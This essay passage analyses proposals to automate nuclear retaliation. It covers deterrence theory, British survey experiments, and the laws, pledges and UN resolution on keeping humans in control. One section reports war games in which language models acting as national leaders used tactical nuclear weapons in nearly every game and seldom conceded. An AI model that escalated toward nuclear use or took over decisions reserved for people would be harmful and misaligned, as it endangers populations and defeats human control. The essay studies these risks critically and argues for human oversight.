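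O'Brien expects the data to be unreliable, because an enemy has every reason to flood American sensors with misleading signals before a war and will attack the sensors and the links between them once it starts. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every stone. People would also struggle with false and missing data, but they are used to ambiguity, and O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would do better.

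People also overlook evidence they already have, as an example from O'Brien shows. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the two sets of photographs only in January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade an island that probably had nuclear warheads on it. O'Brien is happy for AI to find such connections for analysts, but wants it to be a "decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself".

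Such a program would still depend on the data its owners chose to give it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. More data would usually correct such a bias, but there is no record of past nuclear wars to draw on.

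A flaw in the software would also tempt an attacker, who could use it to prevent retaliation or, if he wanted two of his enemies to fight each other, to trigger a launch. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this access launched a nuclear attack. Keeping the system off the internet would not be enough, since Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer attack, got into an Iranian nuclear plant that was also disconnected. Lowther and McGiffin quote a specialist who expects machine learning to help defend command networks. It may well do so, but the defence of an automatic launch system must never fail.

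O'Brien's strongest point is that the submarines on patrol would survive a first strike. There might be no one left with the authority to order them to retaliate, but O'Brien lists cheaper ways to deal with that than an automatic system: mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or a letter of last resort in each submarine. Lowther and McGiffin object to absorbing a first strike because so many Americans would die in it, but automatic retaliation would hardly save them if deterrence failed.

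Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree that stronger second-strike forces are a nuclear power's surest protection against automated threats, and add that such forces reduce the temptation to automate. The ChinaTalk conversation with two former officials also covered why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, grants that a dead hand has one real advantage, which is that retaliation still follows if any part of the command system fails. But in a journal article reported by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, he argues that deterrence also needs time, communication and the chance to reassess, all of which depend on people. Accountability would also be lost. O'Brien quotes a 1970s IBM training document, which said that "a computer can never be held accountable"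 and so must never make a management decision. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the President would be accountable for the responses he had chosen, but it would be harder to hold him responsible for a launch that followed from a bad match.

### Why giving up control might make a threat believable

The certainty of an automatic response can also help deter an attack. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because the country that carries it out will probably be destroyed in return. In books published in 1960 and 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a leader might make such a threat believable by giving up some control. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and if the other driver sees this, he has to.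 Schelling also imagined two mountaineers tied together. Neither will believe that the other would jump off the cliff, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where both might slip. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

An obvious way for a state to make itself unable to back down is to hand the decision to retaliate to a computer. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Schelling wrote of a "little black box" that would respond automatically, and thought that an enemy would then have less reason to test his intentions "in a war of nerves". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

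A little algebra shows what the threat has to achieve. Let *G* be what the opponent gains by crossing the line and *L* what he loses in a nuclear attack. Let *p* be the probability of an attack if he crosses, and *a* the probability of one by accident if he does not. Crossing is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and holding back is worth −*aL*. He therefore holds back if

(*p* − *a*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

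Suppose an opponent would lose 20 times as much from a nuclear attack as he would gain by crossing a line. If a human leader has only a 3 per cent chance of carrying out the threat, and never fires by accident, the opponent crosses. If a computer raises the chance to 10 per cent, he holds back. But if the computer also has a 7 per cent chance of firing by mistake, he crosses after all, because holding back lowers his risk of attack only from 10 to 7 per cent. An unreliable machine is therefore a poor tool for this kind of bargaining, unless the opponent expects that giving way will get it switched off.

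The theory also requires the opponent to know about the machine and believe that it is on, just as the other driver must see the steering wheel thrown away. Lowther and McGiffin's President could presumably switch the system back to manual as easily as he had switched it to automatic, so he would not have given up control. The strategy also fails if both sides use it, because two drivers who have both thrown away their steering wheels will crash.

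An American dead hand would threaten retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, which is already about the most believable nuclear threat. Schelling's argument is more useful to a leader whose threat would otherwise sound like a bluff, such as one who invades a neighbour and threatens nuclear war against anyone who helps the neighbour.

### How British voters and MPs responded to an automated threat

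Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of that kind in three survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft on the Russian forces there.

The warning came in three versions. In the ambiguous version, Putin does not mention nuclear weapons, and the text adds only that Russia's radars and satellites could detect NATO's missiles and aircraft. In the human-controlled version, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or aircraft. In the automated version, he makes the same threat but announces that AI will launch the weapon as soon as the early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.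 Participants given either nuclear version also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and those given the automated version read that the system was switched on.

Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures whether the threat is credible. They also said whether they would support Britain in crossing it, which measures whether the threat works. The published paper concentrates on the comparison between human control and automation:

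| Effect of automation | Study 1: 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
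| Perceived chance of nuclear use by accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automation had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat of either kind had already shifted opinion about as far as it would go.

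In the 2025 version of the paper, which gives the results for the ambiguous warning, making the threat explicitly nuclear also had a large effect, separate from that of automation. The share of the public who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. A leader who wants to frighten the British public can therefore achieve much of the effect with an explicit nuclear threat, without building an automated system.

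The wording of Study 1 made a large difference more likely, since it told people that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. A real system might well include an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence from Study 2, along with the matching one about Putin making the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible than the human-controlled one. The effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as in Study 1 but was no longer statistically significant.

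For the study of MPs, Schwartz and Horowitz used the milder wording from Study 2. Because there were so few participants, they showed each MP both nuclear threats, in random order, after the ambiguous one. The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely in the two cases, but the share who would cross the line was about nine percentage points lower when a computer was in charge, a net change of about ten people in a sample of 117. Seeing both versions may have drawn the MPs' attention to the computer, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of participants adjusting their answers to please researchers.

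Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might back down from a threat they found no more believable. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the computer, which is unfamiliar and cannot be bargained with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could blame a machine that nobody had faced before.

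The result looks even stranger under the formula for Schelling's argument, because the MPs had, if anything, slightly less reason to avoid crossing the line under automation. By their own average estimates, crossing it raised the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points under Putin's control (38.5 minus 26.3) and about 11 under automation (39.1 minus 28.2). In Study 1, automation likewise raised the perceived risk of an accident by about as much as the perceived risk of crossing the line. So the people who became less willing to fight under automation were probably not comparing the two risks. Perhaps they wanted the crisis to end before the machine made a mistake, or simply found the idea of automated control frightening.

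Apart from chance, the two groups in Study 1 differed only in what they read about who would make the decision, so that difference must have caused the gap between them. But nobody was in danger, and an MP answering a questionnaire lacks a minister's intelligence briefings and contact with allies. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size, though the three studies do not fully agree even on the direction. Automation raised credibility among the public but not among MPs, and it significantly reduced support for crossing the line in only two of the three studies.

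The experiments told all participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, so they did not test whether people would believe it, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in their 2026 article that a real government would have trouble proving that its system existed. It would be unlikely to share the source code, leaders are known to dislike giving up control, and if automation brings an advantage, a leader has good reason to bluff. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, and people thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the system was really on, the 12.3-point effect in Study 1 would fall to less than four points. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a modest chance might worry an opponent enough, and that the claim would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war, or an autocrat who did not trust his own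 generals.

The researchers call the effects meaningful but modest, think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, and advise NATO countries not to do it. They have not tested whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear first strike, which is what Lowther and McGiffin want it to do, and they leave peacetime deterrence to later research. The experiments give more support for a dead hand to a government planning an invasion than to one worried about a surprise attack.

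### Language models in the leader's place

Lowther and McGiffin's machine would choose from a list that a President had approved. A machine that assessed a crisis and made its own choice would take over much more of a leader's work. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested language models in that role in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) describes the games as crises over borders, scarce resources and the survival of a regime. Each model chose its moves from a ladder that ran from surrender and diplomatic protest up to full strategic nuclear war. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns.

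At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, which are much less serious than use. Payne's summary, quoted by Belshaw in *It's so over*, supports the claim that the weapons were used. Payne wrote that tactical weapons were used in almost all the games, that three quarters reached threats of strategic nuclear war, and that the models showed little sense of horror.

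The models rarely gave way. The Jerusalem Post reports that when they calmed a crisis, they generally reduced the violence without conceding anything, even if they were losing badly. Their threats tended to make the other side escalate rather than submit. Schelling's driver wins only if the other driver swerves, so a credible threat may be useless or even harmful against an opponent that behaves like these models. If two countries both relied on such software, each could make the other more dangerous.

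The 95 per cent rate of nuclear use would have been lower in shorter games. The games averaged about 16 turns, and if the chance of a first nuclear use were the same on every turn, 18 per cent per turn would be enough to produce that rate. A senior researcher at RAND has also asked whether the design encouraged escalation. A model given a ladder of moves with nuclear war at the top may treat the ladder as a cue to the game's purpose, and its only information about real nuclear war comes from its training text, much of which is fiction and theory.

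ChinaTalk describes AI systems in war games as more trigger-happy than humans. Payne's games don't show whether this is true, because the models played one another and no people played the same crises. Schwartz and Horowitz report results from human war games run by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in which the highest rate of nuclear attack they give is 21 per cent of groups. That is far below the 95 per cent in Payne's games, but the human players faced a different crisis under different rules. A fair comparison would put experienced officials and models through the same scenario, with the same moves and number of turns.

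The games are even weaker as forecasts of what governments will do. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) accepts a newspaper's description of the models as readier than humans to start a nuclear war, but argues that the fear of an AI launch distracts people from more realistic dangers. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which builds on Payne's work, even sees a benefit in the models, which could help people think about escalation and bargaining in new ways.

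Payne is more concerned about models advising human strategists, which he says they already do. Slovic and Lin (2026) share this concern. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that present AI systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information during a crisis. An AI adviser that seldom suggests concessions would pose this danger even if the President made every decision.

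Advice of this kind could also get into a dead hand years before a crisis. Staff would have to draft the scenarios and responses for the President's peacetime conference, and by then they might well use a language model. If the drafts left out concessions, as the models did in Payne's games, the President could still add some at the conference, but once the system was on automatic, it could choose only from the responses he had approved.

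## Laws and pledges that keep a human in the decision

No nuclear power has joined a treaty that forbids building a dead hand. Since 2022, though, four nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, the US Congress has passed a one-sentence policy on the subject, and the UN General Assembly has voted 118 to 9 for human control. Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons, and three of those had already made much the same promise.

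All these texts are short, and small differences in wording matter. If a government promises to keep a human in "the decision", the President must still make the choice, but machines could replace every launch crew. A promise about "execution" would keep humans in the crews' role but may do little about the use of computers to warn the President that an attack is under way.

### The American promise of 2022 and its European versions

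In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security, led by Eric Schmidt, recommended limits on using AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Defense Department officials found Chris McGuire's suggestion of a similar limit weird, but he told ChinaTalk that a sentence on it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they "had bigger fish to fry". The sentence appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation.

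The pledge is to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. It does not mention AI, so it covers a simple relay or seismic sensors as well as a neural network. It also assumes that the President decides. Even if approving a list of responses in advance counts as deciding, Lowther and McGiffin's dead hand would break the pledge at the warning stage, because in automatic mode no person would check the evidence of an attack.

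"Critical" is the vaguest word in the sentence. Software already turns satellite readings into missile tracks without a person approving each track. The government can call this step routine rather than critical because officers examine the result, and it could say the same of a program that ranked the President's options.

Britain and France adopted their own versions later in 2022, promising "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions". "Sovereign" does not specify who decides, which suits Britain, where submarine commanders may have to act on a letter from a prime minister who has died. "Control and involvement" is vaguer than "in the loop". An officer who watches a machine and may interrupt it is involved, and arguably in control, even if the weapon can fire without the officer's approval.

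A posture review states one administration's policy, and the next can drop it. The Trump administration has kept the promise, at least in substance. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, calls human control a "long-standing commitment". It uses the European wording, so it leaves out the phrase "in the loop", which the earlier American promise included.

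### What Congress wrote

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which did not become law, would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Unlike a pledge, a spending ban is legally binding, and Congress had used a similar one for missile defence in section 224. The bill covered only machines that choose for themselves, so it would probably have allowed McKittrick's relay, which does only what the President orders.

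The provision that did become law is section 1638(b) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 (Public Law 118-159, 138 Stat. 2181), dated 23 December 2024. It states that American policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists the functionality of weapons systems, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about nuclear use. The text is reprinted on CustomsMobile, a website that carries the notes to the US Code.

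The last of these phrases bears on both political command and launch crews, though it is more explicit about the crews. "Decisions by the President" implies that the President has made one. If a computer chose to launch on its own, there would be no presidential decision to execute, and an officer who turned a key would be carrying out the computer's choice. "Positive human actions in execution" expressly requires people to act in carrying out the decision. The President cannot meet this requirement by deciding, because that only authorises the launch. Someone further down the chain of command has to act, as a Minuteman crew does when it turns its keys.

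The phrase about validating communications covers the step in between, when officers check that an order is genuine. It requires the check to have integrity but does not require a person to do it, so a program that compared the codes reliably could meet the requirement.

The sentence covers only AI, so it leaves out the electronic relay in *WarGames*, which contains no AI but would still violate the principle. Lowther and McGiffin's plan is a harder case because their crews would still turn the keys. Whether the plan complies depends on whether a response that the President approved in peacetime counts as a "decision by the President" when a machine selects it during an attack. The text is unclear on this, but the more natural reading is that it does not count, since the President has not decided to use the weapons on that occasion.

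The section also has no legal force. Its title begins with "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without legal effect. The sentence uses "should not", which is weaker than "may not", and it gives no official a task, withholds no money and sets no penalty. AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in Georgetown University's database of AI laws, overstates the section by summarising it as requiring human action.

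Congress has been much stricter about the equipment used in nuclear command. A 2017 provision, printed in the same notes, bars the Pentagon from buying nuclear deterrence systems that depend on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for a single year, but only after certifying to Congress that the risks are under control. An AI system that replaced the launch crews would need no such waiver, although it would go against a statement of policy.

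### One sentence from Biden and Xi

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American diplomats had sought this for about two years. Pranay Vaddi, then in charge of arms control at the National Security Council, would not call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate summaries of the meeting, and Vaddi considers that a win by the standards of arms control with China.

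The pledge requires a human only for authorisation. Either country could remove its launch crews and let software write every warning without breaking the pledge, as long as a person made the final choice. It does not specify which person, so a leader could delegate the choice to a general or to officers in a bunker.

This narrowness is probably why China accepted it. McGuire notes that Chinese officials are rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy, and a promise about warning systems or crews would have revealed to the Americans something about how Chinese forces work.

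### The United Nations resolution

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 about a resolution on AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it in submitting the draft. In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are gone. The demand covers these systems whether or not they use AI.

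The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It invites them to tell other governments voluntarily how they put this into practice, as far as national security allows. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The preamble lists dangers including automation bias, intrusion, false outputs and shorter response times.

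The resolution covers whole command systems, so it applies to every step from warning to launch. It is also legally the weakest of the adopted texts, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they contain the word "demands".

| Text | Warning | Authorisation | Transmission | Execution | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Takes a presidential decision for granted | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" | Policy of one administration |
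| British and French pledges, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Takes a "sovereign" decision for granted | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" | Policy of each government |
| US bill, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Probably not, if a leader gives the order | None, since it did not pass |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | Political statement by two leaders |
| Section 1638(b), 2024 | No | Takes a presidential decision for granted | Yes, against harm from AI | Yes, against harm from AI | Statement of policy, no penalty |
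| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not legally binding |

### Who voted against it, and why

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The eight opponents were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Bjertén and Varella, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The Central African Republic cast the additional vote against.

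Britain, France and the United States said the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated their promise of human control. The complaint has some basis, because the preamble mentions the benefits of AI for disarmament, such as better verification, but not its possible use in catching false alarms.

Other governments shared the complaint but drew different conclusions. Australia wanted the text to say more about opportunities but voted in favour, as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records. Switzerland took the same position and also voted in favour, though its delegate thought the text might exaggerate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities. The Swiss and Japanese statements are in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).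 Australia and Japan both rely on American nuclear protection but voted differently, so an ally's worries about deterrence did not dictate the vote either.

The three Western powers probably also disliked the resolution's scope. They have promised human control over actions they classify as critical, whereas the resolution calls for it over whole systems and for governments to explain how they achieve it. A government buying AI for early warning has reason to prefer its own wording.

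The United States had a broader objection to UN involvement, which it raised over a separate resolution on military AI in general. It had supported that resolution in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. This concern may well have influenced its vote on nuclear command too, but it cannot explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the general resolution.

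Russia made the most detailed case against the nuclear text. Its delegate called the resolution premature, arguing that governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so states could interpret any commitment differently. Russia also wanted the subject discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons, as part of wider talks on strategic stability (the conditions under which neither side is tempted to strike first).

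The point about definitions is a good one, and Switzerland made a milder version of it while voting yes. But China and the United States agreed on a sentence without defining its words, and Russia could publish its own definition. The resolution's preamble cites pledges by the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but none by Russia. If officers make the final choice in Perimeter, Russia could truthfully repeat the Biden–Xi sentence. It may be withholding a pledge to keep its rivals uncertain, or because it wants something in return.

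China's position is less clear. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China did not vote against it, so it must have abstained. In the debate before the vote, China's delegate spoke only about a different resolution, on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. The delegate objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said each country should adopt transparency measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. China accepts the principle of human control, but it would raise the same objection to a request to publish nuclear doctrine and explain how it works.

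Egypt voted in favour but had the opposite complaint. It regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text's ambition to try to win over nuclear-weapon states that then did not support it anyway.

### Developments in 2026

Meanwhile, the American military has been adopting more AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two heads of US Strategic Command. In October 2024 the commander said that advanced AI gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. By March 2026 his successor was calling AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse vast amounts of data.

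These statements are consistent with the pledges, which allow AI to assist people, but they make the meaning of "critical" more important. If AI interprets most of the data that reaches Strategic Command, the human in the loop for "informing" the President may be reading a summary with no practical way to check it.

Diplomacy has produced little in the same period. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired early in the year. The United States, Britain and France had said they wanted the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to succeed, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The conference therefore produced no agreed text, including on AI.

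At the start of December, the parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control. None of these parties has nuclear weapons, and Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

The nuclear-weapon states were consulting one another while President Trump talked about denuclearisation, according to a news report published in November beside Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026). These consultations are closer to the forum that Russia asked for, although it is unclear whether they cover AI.

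### Checking a promise about software

A promise about who makes a decision is much harder to check than the number of missiles, which inspectors can count, or the presence of silos, which satellites can photograph. A government could show inspectors a program that waits for human approval and install a different one after they left. It would hesitate to show them even the program it really used, because anyone who studied the code might find a way to block or cause a launch. Lowther and McGiffin's system would look the same in manual and automatic mode until someone turned the switch.

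Satellite images of officers arriving at a launch control centre for their shift would not show whether a launch requires them. Soviet missile silos had crews throughout the 1980s, but Perimeter could launch the missiles without them.

ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as the main limits on the UN resolution. Rivalry makes verification more necessary but less likely, because the governments that distrust each other most have the strongest reasons both to want proof and to refuse to give it.

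Supporters can answer that this promise needs less policing than a limit on missiles, because each country has a selfish reason to keep it. Secretly building extra missiles may give a country an advantage over a rival that keeps its word, whereas a country that secretly automates its launch decision risks destroying itself by mistake. This argument is persuasive in peacetime but weaker for a government that expects an attack on its leaders and thinks only a machine can guarantee retaliation. That situation led Soviet engineers to design an automatic trigger.

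A country's own legislature can also get information that foreign inspectors cannot. In 2013 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to report any "unplanned, irregular, or abnormal event" in the nuclear command system within 14 days, whether a person or a system had caused it. Congress removed the paragraph from that part of the code later the same year. A similar rule would at least alert people outside the military to a failure of human control, though it would do nothing to convince China or Russia that humans remain in control.

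### What counts as control

None of the adopted texts defines control. The pledges forbid a machine to decide, but they permit launch on warning. A President who hears of an attack from a computer, has six minutes to think and approves the recommended option complies with every text, as does one who spends an hour questioning the evidence.

The vagueness of "human control" helped China and the United States agree on it, because neither had to say how much control humans would have. A demand for a minimum decision time would have exposed their launch procedures and perhaps ended the talks. But the phrase fits both countries' existing practices, so the agreement does not change them.

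A useful definition of a human decision would have to state what the person needs to make one. Clifford Johnson's lawsuit against launch on warning suggested enough time for competent judgement and evidence that does not all come from one electronic source. A third condition would be a chance to refuse that the system cannot override. A government could turn these conditions into rules. For example, it could forbid anyone to recommend a launch to the President until two independent kinds of sensor have reported an attack. The military would object that waiting for the second report could mean losing the silos, but the President could still retaliate with submarines.

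Officers' ability to catch a machine's errors is easier to measure. Suppose the military slipped false alarms into a warning crew's work and recorded how many the crew accepted. If officers wrongly accept a proportion *p* of such alarms, and the tests are independent, the chance that they catch all of *n* is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, this is about 5 per cent. If officers handled 300 false alarms without a mistake, that would therefore be good evidence that they get fewer than one in 100 wrong. Warning officers held about 2,500 routine conferences a year in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, 300 tests would add modestly to their workload.

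The tests are themselves risky because a simulated attack could get into the live warning system, as one did in November 1979. Testing on a separate simulator avoids this danger, but officers who know they are in a simulator may be quicker to doubt the screen. The results would also apply only to the kinds of error the testers had thought of.

### Advice, plans and the silence of the shorter texts

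The Biden–Xi statement and section 1638(b) do not mention advice to the President. Both would allow AI to write the warning, describe the enemy's intentions and recommend a strike, as long as the President made the decision and crews carried it out. Agahi warns that such assessments could sway a decision without accounting for important uncertainties.

The American, British and French pledges cover more, because "informing" a decision includes advice, but they still require only that a person take part. Kimball points to another gap, which concerns the plans people prepare long before a crisis. If AI helps to choose targets and draft options in peacetime, its speed could tempt officers to approve more plans than they can properly examine, even with months to review them. The President would later choose among those plans in minutes.

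McGuire's point that AI will greatly improve early warning is a strong argument against keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether. The argument does not apply to a narrower proposal to require officers to tell the President which part of a warning or recommendation came from AI, and whether any independent evidence supports it. This would take a few seconds of the briefing, though a President under pressure might well ignore the information.

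### Whether a human weakens the threat

Some supporters of deterrence think any pledge to keep a human in the decision helps the enemy. If retaliation needs a living person's approval, an attacker can hope to kill that person or frighten them into doing nothing. Schelling's argument about the game of chicken supports the same objection. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window leaves it to the other driver to swerve, and a leader who promises to keep control has given up the equivalent move.

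The pledges limit governments less than this suggests, because they do not require the human to be the President. A government that fears for its leaders can delegate the decision to generals, as the United States has done, or leave written instructions for submarine commanders, as Britain has. An attacker would then have to reach all of these people to prevent retaliation. A government that makes the pledge does give up the ability to threaten retaliation that no human could stop, but that threat is more useful to an invader than to a country that only wants to deter a nuclear attack on itself.

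Because nobody can verify the promise, it also weakens deterrence less than a verified promise would. An enemy who doubts that the American system waits for a human still has to fear that it could launch without one. But the same doubt makes the promise less reassuring, and an enemy who suspects a hidden automatic system may attack the command network early in a crisis.

### Turning the principle into rules

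Arms Control Today argues that governments need agreements to turn the broad principle of human authority into operational safeguards. The UN resolution's proposal that each nuclear state publish its policy is the easiest to carry out. Sceptics can fairly object that a government willing to automate in secret would also be willing to publish a false policy. But a published policy still gives engineers and officers inside the system something to cite when a superior asks them to remove a safeguard, and it makes later changes more visible.

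Nuclear powers could go further by agreeing to ban particular designs, which would avoid the dispute over what "human control" means. An obvious candidate is the countdown version of Perimeter, which would have launched unless somebody stopped it. A ban could cover any system that sends a launch order without a living person approving it at the time. Russia's complaint about definitions would be weaker against a rule this specific, though Russia might answer that even discussing it would reveal how Perimeter works. The ban would be as hard to verify as the present pledges.

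Congress could rewrite section 1638(b) in the form of the Huawei rule. The law would bar spending on any system, with or without AI, that could authorise or carry out a nuclear launch without human action, and the Secretary of Defense would certify each year that none existed. Including systems without AI would close the loophole for a simple relay. A rule against automatic authorisation protects the President's powers as Commander in Chief, although a President might object that it interferes with them. Congress also already decides which equipment the nuclear command system may contain. The harder problem is drafting the law so that approval must come after an attack has begun. Otherwise, the Pentagon could argue that a President who switched on a dead hand in January had supplied the human action for a launch in June.
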